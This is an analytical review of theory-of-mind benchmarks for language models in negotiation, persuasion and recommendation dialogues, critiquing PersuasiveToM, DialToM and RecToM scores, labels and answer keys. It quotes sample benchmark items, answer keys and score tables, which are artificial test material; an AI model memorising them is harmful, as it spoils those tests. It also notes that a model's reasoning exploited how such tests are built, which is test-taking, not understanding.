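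Li and colleagues also looked for this knowledge inside the models, which process text in a sequence of layers. They took the internal activity that a dialogue produced at one layer, fed it into a second copy of the model and asked that copy the benchmark questions. Activity from the first few layers gave the best answers, while activity from layer 24 of Llama 3 gave a score of at most 9% on any question. They conclude that the models encode mental states early. A simpler explanation is that activity in the first layers is still close to the words, so the second copy may have recovered the dialogue from it and worked out the answers on its own. With activity from the first layer, the copy scored 37.4% on the first camper's desires, almost as much as the ordinary model.

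In *Distilling Bayesian Belief States into Language Models for Auditable Negotiation* (2026), a model with 70 billion parameters had a fair idea of what its partner wanted most within a few exchanges. It had to predict the full order of the partner's assigned priorities after each of the partner's first five remarks, and earlier predictions counted for more. It got the full order right 37.3% of the time and the top item 63.0%, compared with 16.6% and 34.0% for random guessing. Nobody could score 100%, because one remark rarely reveals the whole order.

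A negotiator also has to use this knowledge. In one of Kwon and colleagues' dialogues, the partner said they were good at making fire and could give up all the wood. The tested models failed to use this in their counter-offers, and they tended to accept unfair proposals in general. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) describes a similar pattern in language models that bargain with each other. The models often knew what the other side valued, but this had little effect on their strategy.

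## Can a model follow the changing mind of a person being persuaded?

The campers in NegotiationToM keep the same priorities throughout, and the dialogue only adds evidence about them. In persuasion, the wishes of the person being persuaded are supposed to change, and Yu and colleagues built PersuasiveToM to test whether a model can follow that change. They took 15 conversations from each of the 35 domains of DailyPersuasion, the collection written by GPT-4, for a total of 525. The conversations average 4.9 rounds of about 61 words each and come with 18,878 questions in total.

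### Eight questions about a garden tour

In the sample conversation, Bob wants Alice to join a tour of a botanical garden, but Alice wants to go shopping. Bob first mentions the garden's exotic flowers, and Alice asks what is special about them. He answers that some of the plants grow nowhere else. Alice finds this interesting but isn't sure it's worth giving up shopping for. In the third round, Bob brings up the garden's history and expert guides. Alice is intrigued but still wants to shop.

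After each round, a model answers up to eight questions. The answer key for the second round looks like this:

| Question | Correct answer | Number of options |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's desire | to persuade Alice to join the tour | 2 |
| Bob's belief about Alice's attitude | she is curious | 4 |
| Bob's intention | to make the tour feel unique or scarce | 6 |
| Alice's desire | neutral about joining | 3 |
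| Alice's belief about Bob's attitude | he is excited | 4 |
| Alice's intention | she is curious but not yet convinced | 4 |
| Bob's next strategy | mention the garden's history | 4 |
| Is that strategy effective? | yes | 2 |

Yu and colleagues classify the first six questions as reasoning and the last two as application, because a persuader could use the answers to the last two to decide what to do next.

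The labels fit the definitions of desire and intention only loosely. The desire question about Alice is whether she is likely to join the tour, which is a forecast of what she will do. Her desire to go shopping stays the same in all three rounds. Her "intention" is labeled as wanting to go shopping in the first round, which is a desire, and as curiosity in the second, which is an attitude.

### What the models scored

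Yu and colleagues tested eight models, all released in 2024 or earlier and since superseded. The strongest was the August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The other seven were GPT-4o mini and six open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B, GLM4 9B, InternLM2.5 7B and Mixtral 8x7B. Scores are percentages of correct answers, and the last column gives the lowest and highest scores among those seven when they answered without written reasoning.

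| | Chance | People | GPT-4o | GPT-4o, chain-of-thought | Seven other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuader's desire | 50.0 | 100.0 | 98.8 | 96.5 | 58.8 to 98.2 |
| Persuader's belief | 25.0 | 92.3 | 89.5 | 83.6 | 66.3 to 82.5 |
| Persuader's intention | 16.7 | 78.0 | 46.0 | 46.1 | 39.9 to 46.0 |
| Persuadee's desire | 33.3 | 84.6 | 50.1 | 68.7 | 61.4 to 71.5 |
| Persuadee's belief | 25.0 | 87.9 | 80.0 | 83.6 | 64.1 to 79.1 |
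| Persuadee's intention | 25.0 | 94.5 | 88.8 | 87.5 | 82.3 to 87.6 |
| Next strategy | 25.0 | 86.8 | 73.0 | 77.1 | 58.9 to 65.5 |
| Is it effective? | 50.0 | 97.8 | 97.6 | 95.9 | 56.9 to 96.8 |

On the two desire questions, GPT-4o nearly always identifies what the persuader wants, but is right only half the time about whether the persuadee will go along. Yu and colleagues attribute this gap to the persuader's goal staying the same while the persuadee's attitude changes.

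The persuader's score is a weak point of comparison, though. Every persuader in the collection wants the persuadee to accept the proposal, so the correct answer has the same content in every round of every dialogue. A program that always chose that answer would score 100% without reading the dialogue, even with the options shuffled.

Llama 3.1 8B nevertheless scored only 58.8%, and Qwen2.5 7B fell from 96.3% to 74.6% when it reasoned in writing. Both models could presumably tell that Bob was in favour of the tour, but the wording of the template may have confused them. Read literally, the question is whether the persuader himself is likely to do what he is urging someone else to do, which here means Bob's own weekend plans.

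The persuadee's score is a better test because the correct answer changes. When the models answered directly, GPT-4o came last, 21 points behind the far smaller InternLM2.5 7B. With chain-of-thought prompting, GPT-4o rose to 68.7% and InternLM fell to 50.8%. This reversal would be surprising if the question mainly measured how well a model understands people.

GPT-4o's belief scores also suggest that it could follow Alice's attitude. It correctly answered 89.5% of the questions about what Bob believes *her* attitude to be, where the correct answer moves from "hesitant" to "curious" to "considering". The wrong options usually include a positive, a neutral and a negative attitude, so answering correctly requires a fair estimate of how Alice feels about the tour. GPT-4o apparently lacked a way to convert that estimate into "likely", "neutral" or "not likely" that agreed with the answer key.

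### The trouble is in the middle

Yu and colleagues also found that the models made most of their mistakes about the persuader's desire at the beginning of a conversation, when little of the argument had appeared. Mistakes about the persuadee's desire peaked in the middle, when the persuadee hesitates, which is harder to recognise than an opening refusal or agreement at the end. Yu and colleagues conclude that the models still have trouble with shifts in desire.

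The sample conversation suggests a second reason. In round two, Alice finds the tour interesting but doubts it's worth missing her shopping, and the answer key labels her neutral. In round three, she finds it intriguing but still wants to shop, and the key labels her not likely to join. The two replies are so similar that a reasonable person might call both neutral, but a model that did so would lose the point for round three. Mistakes should cluster in the middle if models can't follow a change of mind, but also if the labels are most arbitrary there.

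To tell these explanations apart, one could have several people label each middle round and keep only the rounds on which they agree. If the models still did much worse on those rounds than at either end of the dialogue, the labels would no longer be a good explanation for the gap.

A program could also do well in the first and last rounds without tracking the persuadee's state of mind. Since the persuadees in DailyPersuasion move from reluctance towards agreement, it could always answer "not likely" in the first round, "likely" in the last and "neutral" in between. The paper compares the models only with random guessing, so readers can't tell how much of their 60% to 70% this rule would achieve.

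The way the persuadees talk may make the change easier to spot than in real life. Zhang and Zhou (2025) observe in *Persuasion Should be Double-Blind* that in dialogues generated by a language model, the persuadee sometimes adopts the persuader's arguments by mistake while stating their own view. Leo, who wants to stay at home, would be unlikely to argue Dana's case for her.

### More right answers, fewer complete dialogues

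Yu and colleagues also report consistency scores for whole dialogues. On the persuadee's desires, chain-of-thought prompting raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 50.1% to 68.7%, but its consistency score fell from 19.4% to 6.6%.

A model can answer more questions correctly than another and still have a lower consistency score. In a set of ten dialogues with five questions each, one model might get two dialogues entirely right and 15 of the remaining 40 questions, for 25 correct answers out of 50 and a consistency score of 20%. Another might get one dialogue entirely right and 29 of the remaining 45 questions. It has 34 correct answers but a consistency score of 10%, because it makes a mistake or two in almost every dialogue. Written reasoning could have this effect on GPT-4o if it corrected the answers on easy rounds but left one disputed middle round wrong in nearly every dialogue.

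The other models make this explanation less convincing. Yu and colleagues give both scores for five models, again for the persuadee's desires:

| | Accuracy, direct | Whole dialogues, direct | Accuracy, chain-of-thought | Whole dialogues, chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.9 | 22.3 | 68.6 | 19.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 65.2 | 19.1 | 67.6 | 20.5 |
| InternLM2.5 7B | 71.5 | 24.7 | 50.8 | 6.6 |
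| GPT-4o mini | 70.7 | 23.4 | 66.3 | 16.1 |
| GPT-4o | 50.1 | 19.4 | 68.7 | 6.6 |

In the first four rows, accuracies between 65% and 72% always come with consistency scores between 16% and 25%, and InternLM's accuracy of 50.8% comes with a consistency score of 6.6%. GPT-4o is the only exception, with a consistency score of 19.4% at an accuracy of 50.1% and 6.6% at an accuracy of 68.7%. It would fit the pattern if its two consistency scores were swapped.

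The most likely explanation is probably that somebody swapped two numbers. It wouldn't be the paper's only such slip. The text reports annotator agreement on the persuadee's desires and the persuader's intentions, but the table beside it assigns the same two figures to the persuader's desires and the persuadee's intentions. The unrounded consistency scores, 19.35% and 6.57%, are also odd, because no number of dialogues up to 525 can produce both. Either they come from different sets of dialogues or at least one of them is wrong.

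If the consistency scores were swapped, written reasoning helped GPT-4o on both accuracy and consistency. If the accuracies were swapped, it hurt GPT-4o on both. In that case, GPT-4o's direct score on the persuadee's desires would be 68.7%, in line with the other models' scores, and it would no longer be in a surprising last place. Only the original answers could show which pair was swapped. Until someone checks them, the 50.1% figure shouldn't be relied on heavily.

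The consistency scores for beliefs and intentions hold no such puzzle. GPT-4o answered 80.0% of the questions about the persuadee's beliefs correctly. If its mistakes were independent of each other, the share of perfect dialogues would be about

$$0.80^{4.9} \approx 0.34$$

or 34%, and its actual consistency score was 36.2%. For the persuadee's intentions, with one question fewer per dialogue, the same calculation gives 63%, against an actual score of 65.7%. Yu and colleagues take the low consistency scores as a sign that models can't follow mental states through a whole dialogue. On beliefs and intentions, they are what GPT-4o's ordinary error rate would produce anyway.

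### Six principles of persuasion as intentions

The lowest scores in the benchmark are for the persuader's intentions. To get a fixed list of options, Yu and colleagues turned to the psychologist Robert Cialdini, whose book *Influence* describes six principles by which people win others over. They translated each principle into something a speaker might intend:

| Cialdini's principle | Why it works on people | Intention in PersuasiveToM |
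|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity | A gift or favour creates a sense of obligation | Make the other person feel accepted through concessions, promises or benefits |
| Scarcity | People act sooner when an opportunity is rare | Make the experience or object seem unique or scarce |
| Consensus | People who are unsure do what others do | Refer to what other people do or have bought |
| Authority | People trust experts | Show expertise and authority |
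| Commitment and consistency | People like to stick to what they have said or done | Get the other person to take a first step |
| Liking | People give in more easily to those they like | Praise the other person or find common ground |

Dana's remark that the hut had only two beds left would count as scarcity. Some of PersuasiveToM's options change Cialdini's principles a good deal. For Cialdini, reciprocity means giving something first, such as a free trial, so that the other person feels obliged to return the favor. PersuasiveToM's option also covers promises and benefits in general, and most attempts at persuasion mention some benefit.

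GPT-4o chose correctly in 46.0% of cases, compared with 78.0% for people. Most models chose the reciprocity option too often. Yu and colleagues suspect that this comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings to train a model to be polite and harmless. They suggest that this training leads a model to expect speakers to offer each other benefits.

The breadth of that option could explain the same pattern. In Yu and colleagues' example of a typical mistake, Bob tells someone who loves Paris that he understands, but that Bali also offers a thrilling adventure, with rafting, volcanoes and hidden waterfalls. GPT-4o chose the option about making the other person feel accepted through benefits. According to the answer key, Bob is trying to make Bali seem unique or scarce. But he opens by acknowledging the other person's taste and then lists things they would enjoy,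 so GPT-4o's answer is at least as good. Removing the word "benefits" from the option could test the two explanations. The pattern should mostly disappear if the wording causes it, but persist if it comes from a training bias.

The models' scores also suggest a problem with the labels. All eight models scored between 39% and 47%, with or without written reasoning. Qwen2.5 7B came within half a point of GPT-4o, although GPT-4o usually did better than the small models on other questions. When models of such different ability score so similarly, it is natural to suspect that the questions they get wrong have debatable answers.

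The human score of 78% shows that people can learn to agree with the answer key, but it may depend on knowing the conventions used to label the dialogues. Three graduate students labelled the first dialogues, and three graduate students supplied the human score. If they were the same people, they had already practised applying those conventions.

Sakurai and Miyao used different categories in *Evaluating Intention Detection Capability of Large Language Models in Persuasive Dialogues* (2024). They turned existing persuasive conversations into multiple-choice questions and classified intentions by "face acts", a term from the study of politeness for what a remark does to someone's self-image or freedom to act. For example, asking for a donation puts pressure on the listener, while thanking them for listening flatters them. Yu and colleagues describe this work as similar to theirs, but present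 their own benchmark as more comprehensive because it also includes questions about beliefs and desires.

Face acts have two advantages as an answer key. They describe what a remark does to the listener, which is closer to theory of mind than a list of sales techniques is. They also apply to both speakers, so the same terms cover refusals and requests, whereas PersuasiveToM has to use one kind of intention for Bob and another for Alice. Under either scheme, a key that allows one answer per remark will have disputable cases, because a remark can do several things at once, as when Dana compliments Leo to put pressure on him.

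### Where the answers come from

People wrote only a small part of PersuasiveToM's answer key. Three graduate students labelled 25 dialogues by hand. Yu and colleagues then used examples of this work to write instructions for the language model DeepSeek-V3, which labelled the persuader's intentions and the persuadee's desires in the remaining 500. In a sample of 100 dialogues, Fleiss's kappa, a measure of agreement between annotators, was 0.76 for the desires and 0.78 for the intentions. That is respectable, but the annotators could still have disagreed on many cases. The paper doesn't make clear whether DeepSeek-V3 was one of them.

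For the intentions, DeepSeek-V3 was given GPT-4's intended strategy for each remark, which the tested models didn't get. Someone who sees only Bob's remark about rare flowers might take it as describing a benefit, but a reader who knows that his strategy is "emphasise rarity" would almost certainly recognise an appeal to scarcity.

The other answers come more directly from DailyPersuasion. Yu and colleagues adapted the correct answers to the belief questions from the tone that the collection records for each remark. This explains some odd answers in the sample, such as Alice's belief in the third round that Bob is "informative". The word fairly describes his tone when he talks about the garden's history, but it's hardly an attitude towards the tour. To answer such a question, a model has to recognise the tone of the most recent remark, but it doesn't have to consider Alice at all.

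It also casts doubt on the one false belief in the sample, Bob's impression in the third round that Alice is considering the tour. The label for his belief comes from the tone of her remark, while the label for her desire comes from DeepSeek-V3. The mismatch may only mean that the two labelling methods gave different results for the same sentence.

Yu and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3 to extract the persuadee's intentions from notes the persuader wrote before each remark. One of the three worked examples in their prompt uses the note "Mary wants excitement, so I'll appeal to her sense of adventure", followed by a plan to describe how thrilling some ruins are. The correct extract is "Mary wants excitement", which is the persuader's view of Mary and not something she said.

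Notes of this kind fit the way DailyPersuasion works. In *Persuading across Diverse Domains*, Jin, Ren and colleagues (2024) trained a persuader that first summarises the intent behind the listener's remark and then reasons about which strategy to use in reply. The number of questions also fits. There are 2,041 questions about the persuadee's intention, almost exactly one fewer per dialogue than about the persuader's. This is as expected if each answer came from the note before the persuader's next remark, because there is no such note after the last round.

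So the correct answer to a question about Alice's intent is Bob's interpretation of it, as written by GPT-4. In a real conversation, his interpretation could be very different from what she intends. Here GPT-4 wrote both speakers, so Bob had little chance to misread her. Some of the notes aren't about the persuadee's mind. In another of the prompts, the correct "intent" of a Mr. Chen is that he "needs further persuasion", which describes the persuader's progress.

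DeepSeek-V3 also wrote the wrong options, and some of them may be true. In one question, the correct answer is that a man called James is more open to the idea. One wrong option is that he is concerned about disruptions, although the persuader's note proposes to address any concerns he has about disruptions. Models scored between 82% and 89% on these questions, so most of the questions can't be this unclear. The scores may be high partly because of how the summaries are worded, since a short verdict on the listener's state is often easy to tell from three invented ones.

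### Predicting the next strategy

In the first of the two application tasks, a model reads the conversation so far and chooses the persuader's next strategy from four options. GPT-4o got 73.0% right, and 77.1% with chain-of-thought prompting. This was the only task on which such prompting helped fairly reliably, raising the scores of six of the eight models. The smaller models scored around 60% to 65%, well above the 25% expected by chance.

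The chance level is misleading here because the three distractors are strategies from other rounds of the same dialogue. After the second round of the garden conversation, for example, one option could be "emphasise rarity", which Bob has just done. A model can rule out that option as a repeat without considering what would appeal to Alice.

Suppose a dialogue has five rounds, each with a different strategy, and a program rules out every strategy it has already seen and guesses among the remaining options. It would always predict the fifth strategy correctly, because all three distractors would have appeared in earlier rounds. It would be right 62.5% of the time for the fourth round, 42% for the third and 31% for the second, an average of 59% across the four rounds.

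Qwen2.5 7B scored almost exactly this, and the best of the seven smaller models scored less than seven points higher. This doesn't show that the models work by elimination, since the calculation assumes that a strategy is easy to recognise once the persuader has used it. Some understanding of the persuadee could account for more of GPT-4o's 73%. Replacing the old strategies with ones that Bob hasn't tried would be an easy way to find out how much.

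### Does any strategy ever fail?

In the last task, the model is told which strategy the persuader will use and must judge whether it is effective. Yu and colleagues report that models do this well, and contrast it with choosing a strategy, which is harder. GPT-4o scored 97.6%, about the same as people.

There are 2,041 of these questions, the same number as for the next strategy, and each is about the strategy the persuader used next. The key marks all three strategies in the sample conversation as effective. Yu and colleagues describe no procedure for finding strategies that failed, and they say the options for these questions took no separate work to produce. The key therefore seems to count every strategy as effective, and if so, the models only had to approve of whatever the persuader did.

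The sample contains a strategy that should have counted as a failure. After the second round, when Alice is neutral, the question is whether mentioning the garden's history will be effective. The answer key lists "yes". Bob mentions it, but in the next round the key lists Alice as not likely to join. If "effective" means that the persuadee becomes more willing, the two answers contradict each other.

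The template also allows the question to ask whether a strategy is *not* effective. That would explain why the chance level is 50% even though the verdict is constant, since the right reply would depend on the wording. It might also explain some of the stranger scores. Gemma 2 9B got only 56.9%, about what one would expect from a model that answers yes to both wordings. Llama 3.1 8B scored 96.4% when answering directly but 77.3% after reasoning in writing, perhaps because it came up with reasons why a strategy might not work. Such doubts would sometimes be right on a fair test of judgement.

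A useful version of this task would need examples of failed strategies. DailyPersuasion would be a poor source because its persuaders nearly always make some progress by the end. PersuasionForGood would be better, since almost half of its persuadees donated nothing, though it would be hard to tell which of the persuader's remarks had put them off.

### How good are people at this?

The human scores come from three graduate students in computer science. Yu and colleagues took the majority vote, and when all three disagreed they picked one of the answers at random. As with NegotiationToM, a vote of three people will usually score higher than one of them would alone.

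According to the paper, the students worked through 50 dialogues, which would contain about 245 questions for most question types. The published percentages fit a smaller number of questions. For example, 84.6% is 77 out of 91, 78.0% is 71 out of 91 and 92.3% is 84 out of 91. The human consistency score on desires, 61.11%, can't be a share of 50 dialogues, but it matches 11 out of 18. Perhaps 50 is the sum of the dialogues that each of the three students read.

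With 91 questions, a score of 84.6% has a margin of error of about seven points either way. People's lead on the persuadee's desires is larger than this margin, even over InternLM's 71.5%, and so is their lead on the persuader's intentions. Their lead over GPT-4o on the persuader's beliefs is only three points, which could easily be due to chance. The consistency scores are even less certain. If 11 out of 18 is right, the true figure for people could be anywhere from about 40% to 80%, though even 40% would be well above any model's consistency score on desires.

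Yu and colleagues acknowledge that models only observe the dialogues in PersuasiveToM, and they would like future benchmarks to have models reason about other agents and try to influence them. They also write that current models "do not perform genuine Theory of Mind reasoning" and mostly rely on a literal reading of the text. Their experiments can't establish this, because that would require questions where a literal reading and an understanding of the speaker lead to different answers. The answers to the belief questions are based on the tone of a remark, so a literal reading is usually enough to get them right.

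### Newer scores will need care

GPT-4o already matches people on several of these questions, and later models may well do better on the rest. Higher scores would be hard to interpret, partly because companies now buy training data with such tests in mind. Turing, which sells training data, describes one such order in *Building 2,000+ Human-Grounded Theory-of-Mind Dialogues for Persuasion Research*. It delivered more than 2,000 persuasion dialogues written by people, with notes on what the speakers believed before, during and after the conversation. Turing says the dialogues should improve a model's performance on benchmarks including PersuasiveToM and NegotiationToM.

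A model might learn how people change their minds from this kind of data. The dialogues are "double-blind" and include a record of how beliefs changed, which is more than DailyPersuasion offers. But a model can also improve by learning how such benchmarks phrase their questions and where they draw the line between "neutral" and "not likely". Those conventions may account for much of the gap between models and people on PersuasiveToM, so learning them could raise a model's score considerably.

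## Can a model use what it infers to predict or choose the next move?

Dana can learn that Leo is worried about getting home on Sunday and still spend the rest of the conversation praising the view from the hut. A language model can make the same mistake. *Position* (Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2024) therefore distinguishes literal theory of mind, the ability to predict what others will do, from functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt to them by responding rationally to their behaviour.

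Riemer and colleagues tested language models in simple games with very simple partners. They found that models that were good at predicting a partner's behavior (literal theory of mind) could be poor at adapting to it (functional theory of mind), and vice versa. In a hypothetical game of rock-paper-scissors, for example, a model might predict that a partner who always plays rock will play it again, but still not play paper. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this the "knowing-doing gap".

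*DialToM* (Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) uses the terms more loosely. In it, literal theory of mind means naming a mental state correctly, and functional theory of mind means using that state to predict or choose an action. Predicting that Leo will ask about the drive home would therefore count as functional in *DialToM* but as literal for Riemer and colleagues. The looser sense is easier to test because a model can predict what people will say without taking part in the conversation.

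Researchers had already found such a gap in short stories. In *SimpleToM* (2024), language models were much better at identifying what a character knew than at predicting or judging what the character did. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) defines the gap as a difference in accuracy:

$$\Delta_{\text{gap}} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{explicit}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{applied}}$$

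Explicit questions are about the mental state itself, and applied questions are about what follows from it. A gap near zero between the two scores can mean that a model is good at both kinds of question or bad at both, so the gap is hard to interpret without the scores themselves.

### Predicting a conversation from six statements

DialToM draws on three collections of conversations between people: 133 counselling sessions on topics such as smoking, 1,300 emotional support chats, and PersuasionForGood. Yadav and colleagues cut them into 5,943 excerpts of about 200 words each.

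For each excerpt, GPT-4o wrote six statements from the point of view of the person receiving help or being persuaded. The statements cover the person's belief, desire, intention, emotion, knowledge and trust (how they view the counsellor, supporter or persuader). GPT-4o also wrote three wrong versions of each statement. In the inference task, a model reads the excerpt and picks the right version.

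In the forecasting task, the model gets only the six correct statements, without the excerpt, and chooses among four continuations of the conversation. One is what the two people actually said next. GPT-4o wrote the other three to fit the wrong mental states.

Yadav and colleagues tested 14 models from 2024 and 2025. Newer versions have since replaced most of them. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the persuasion dialogues, where guessing would score 25%. The last column is for an easier forecasting task, in which the wrong continuations come from other dialogues.

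| | Inference | Forecasting | Easier forecasting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.8 | 87.0 | not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.0 | 19.6 | 67.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.4 | 17.9 | 61.4 |
| Qwen3 235B | 97.9 | 17.9 | 57.6 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 16.9 | 62.0 |
| Kimi K2 | 93.2 | 13.0 | 65.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 94.4 | 10.9 | 64.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.8 | 10.3 | 62.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
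| Mistral 3.2 24B | 74.3 | 7.6 | 65.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 87.9 | 7.1 | 58.2 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 85.3 | 6.5 | 55.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79.3 | 5.6 | 69.0 |
| Mistral Nemo | 56.6 | 5.4 | 56.5 |

Ten of the 14 models scored above 80% on inference, but only Gemini 3 Pro beat chance on forecasting, averaging about 83% across the three collections. The next best forecasting result on any collection was Gemini 2.5 Pro's 38.2% on counselling.

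The gap between the two tasks is 88 points for DeepSeek-V3 and 12 for Gemini 3 Pro. Llama 3.1 8B's gap is fairly small, at 24 points, but only because it does badly on both. Yadav and colleagues conclude that most models can label mental states but can't use them to predict what happens next.

Trust was the hardest state for several of the stronger models. GPT-4.1 answered 78% of the trust questions correctly, compared with at least 96% for every other state. GPT-4o worded some of the trust statements as yes-or-no judgments and others as degrees of trust, so part of the gap may come from options that are hard to tell apart.

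### A persuadee who will give a dollar

In one of the sample items, the persuadee believes that donating to Save the Children is "meaningful and impactful", intends to give $1 of their $2, feels positive about it and trusts the persuader. The four continuations are, in short:

- The persuadee remembers collecting coins for the charity at a childhood church, and mentions television ads about children in terrible conditions.
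- The persuadee is reassured that the money is going somewhere meaningful, and hopes others will give too.
- The persuadee asks about the persuader's volunteering, and has read that the charity rebuilds schools.
- The persuadee has heard of communities the charity has uplifted, and would love to get more people involved.

The real continuation is almost certainly the one about the church. In the original dialogue, the persuadee has just said they have known of the charity since they were very young, so the memory follows naturally. But none of the six statements mentions childhood. In all four continuations, the persuadee approves of the charity and doesn't take back the dollar, so the statements give little reason to prefer one. If anything, they favour the one about a meaningful donation, because it repeats a word from the belief statement.

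Other items are fairer, such as one from the emotional support chats in which the seeker wants to stop an ex from getting in touch. In the real continuation, the supporter suggests sending the ex a certified letter, and the seeker loves the idea. The wrong continuations involve keeping records, seeing a professional or joining a support group. Someone who knew only what the seeker wanted could reasonably pick the letter, since it is the most direct way to make the ex stop.

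### Why the scores are below chance

The persuasion scores come from 184 items. Random guessing would get 25% of them right, give or take about six points, but 12 of the 14 models scored below that range. A model that couldn't use the statements and simply guessed would have done better, so these 12 must have systematically preferred one of the wrong options.

The persuasion item suggests a reason. GPT-4o wrote the six statements and the wrong continuations, while people wrote the right one. GPT-4o's persuadees say how good they feel about donating, in words close to those of the statements, whereas the real persuadee starts talking about coins. A model that looks for the continuation closest to the statements will therefore tend to choose a wrong one. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that traces of GPT-4o's style may remain in the options despite their checks.

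The easier task supports the same conclusion. All four of its continuations come from real conversations, and the 13 models tested scored between 50% and 69% on the persuasion dialogues. Yadav and colleagues attribute the improvement to topic, since a model can rule out continuations about other subjects. This is plausible for the counselling sessions, where one client talks about alcohol and another about asthma. But every PersuasionForGood dialogue is about the same charity. If the wrong options also came from that collection, topic would have helped little, and the models must have made some use of what the persuadee felt or intended.

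Another experiment shows that even weak models can use the statements. GPT-4o replaced them with contrary ones, so that no continuation fitted and the right answer was "none of the above". Mistral 24B chose that answer for 99.5% of the persuasion items, but for only 1% of a sample of ordinary items to which the researchers had added the same option. So Mistral 24B can detect when people's behaviour flatly contradicts their state of mind, but has difficulty choosing among several continuations that don't contradict it.

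Yadav and colleagues ran this experiment to check that Gemini 3 Pro hadn't memorised the dialogues. Gemini chose "none of the above" for 95.1% of the persuasion items, which counts against memorisation. This result doesn't explain why Gemini is so much better at the ordinary task, because Mistral 24B did even better in this experiment.

### Is it fair to hide the conversation?

Outside a test, people rarely have to predict a conversation from a list of someone's mental states without knowing what anyone has said. Yadav and colleagues accept that the task is artificial, but argue that a model with access to the dialogue could choose the continuation that best matches its latest words or topic, without considering anyone's mental states. They also point to the psychologist Icek Ajzen's theory of planned behaviour, which predicts actions from a few factors such as a person's attitude and sense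 of control.

The comparison with Ajzen is limited. His theory is meant to predict whether someone will do a particular thing, such as donate. One of the six statements about the persuadee, "I will donate $1", already gives the answer, but the statements are much less useful for predicting which anecdote the persuadee will tell.

Yadav and colleagues restored the missing dialogue for 100 items to see how much it matters. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 27.9% with the statements alone, 42.9% with a short summary of the dialogue added and 65.0% with the full dialogue. GPT-5 scored only 22.5% with the full dialogue, and Mistral 24B only 15.8%. The researchers conclude that these two models lack functional theory of mind regardless of context.

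The result shows that missing context isn't the models' only problem. But GPT-5 answered about 95% of the inference questions correctly, and even with the whole dialogue, it preferred GPT-4o's continuations to the real one more than three quarters of the time. It may have been choosing the most sensible thing to say next, which is often not what people say. Researchers could test this by having people write the wrong continuations or having GPT-4o rewrite the real one in its own style. If scores then rose sharply, the problem would be the answer options.

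### Who can answer these questions?

Professional verifiers checked 1,000 of the forecasting items, and Yadav and colleagues kept 523 (52.3%). They report the share as 54.3%, which is the average of the rates for the three collections: 34% for counselling, 68% for emotional support and 61% for persuasion. Most of the published scores are consistent with having been calculated on these 523 items, so the results rest on a small part of the 5,943.

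The verifiers agreed moderately on the forecasting items. Gwet's AC1, a chance-corrected measure of agreement similar to kappa, was 0.62 for persuasion and 0.45 for counselling, compared with about 0.9 for the inference items. For persuasion, the verifiers mostly agreed about the wrong continuations (0.82 to 0.92) but hardly at all about the real one (0.24). Yadav and colleagues say they made the options hard on purpose, and that dropping disputed items leaves only clear ones.

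As evidence, they had a professional counsellor answer 20 of the remaining items, and the counsellor got them all right. A co-author with experience of assessing such sessions got 16 right, as did Gemini 3 Pro. The counsellor's result shows that a skilled person can solve at least some of these items, though with so few questions the counsellor's true accuracy could be as low as 83%. All 20 items came from counselling sessions that used motivational interviewing, in which this counsellor specialises, so knowing what a counsellor would say next may have helped as much as knowing what the client felt. No expert tried the persuasion items.

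The human scores on the inference task are stranger. Crowd workers got 24% of the persuasion questions right, no better than guessing, although they had to score at least 80% on similar questions to qualify. In the sample question, a persuadee has agreed to give a dollar, and the right answer is "I will donate $1 to Save The Children". It's hard to believe that people who can read the dialogue would miss this answer.

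When the three workers got a question wrong, they nearly always chose the same wrong option. Yadav and colleagues take this as a sign that the wrong options were tempting, as they had intended. But a mix-up in the answer key could produce the same pattern. If the workers usually chose the right statement but the key listed the options in a different order, they would nearly always agree with each other but match the key about a quarter of the time. Until someone rules this out, the result is poor evidence that models read these dialogues better than people do.

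### Passing on Gemini's reasoning

Gemini 3 Pro did so much better than the others that Yadav and colleagues tried giving its written reasoning to two weaker models. They masked references to the answer options, cut the last five sentences and added the rest to the prompt. For comparison, they did the same with GPT-5's reasoning. The scores are percentages for the counselling items:

| | No help | GPT-5's reasoning | Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning |
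|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 24B | 5.9 | 7.0 | 60.0 |
| Mistral Nemo | 6.6 | 12.0 | 49.0 |

The researchers conclude that Gemini has a method that other models can learn from. Its reasoning is more thorough than GPT-5's. In a blind comparison of 50 pairs, the language model Claude Opus 4.8 gave Gemini's reasoning 6.0 points out of 8 and GPT-5's 3.9, partly because Gemini more often checked its choice against all six statements. Five of the GPT-5 texts were about an unrelated subject, so a technical fault may have lowered its score.

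But the masked reasoning still reveals answers. In one of the published examples, Gemini's reasoning approvingly quotes the client's words "Um, okay, so my asthma", so a weaker model only has to find the option that contains them. GPT-5's reasoning could reveal its choices too, but only 15% of its choices on the counselling items were right. Leaked answers alone could therefore produce the pattern in the table. A better test would remove the quotations, or give the weaker model Gemini's reasoning about a different item and see whether the method still works.

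In another example, Gemini's reasoning draws on how such tests are made. It includes the observation that in this kind of dataset "the mental state description represents the *interpretation* of the correct conversation segment", followed by a search for the option that the statements might be summarising. This is a good test-taking strategy and could explain some of Gemini's lead. Google withdrew this version of Gemini in March 2026, so nobody can rerun the main test on it, although the researchers have kept its answers.

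### Recommending a film

*RecToM* (Li, Shi and Deng, 2026) covers a milder form of persuasion, in which one person recommends films to another, called the seeker. It has 20,524 questions about 336 conversations between people. The seeker turns down one film and later accepts another in 253 of these, and accepts none in the other 83. The model always sees the conversation so far.

The inference questions are about whether the seeker is likely to watch a film, what the recommender thinks the seeker's attitude to it is, and what each person intends by a remark. The behaviour questions are about which strategies a speaker will use next and whether a given strategy is effective.

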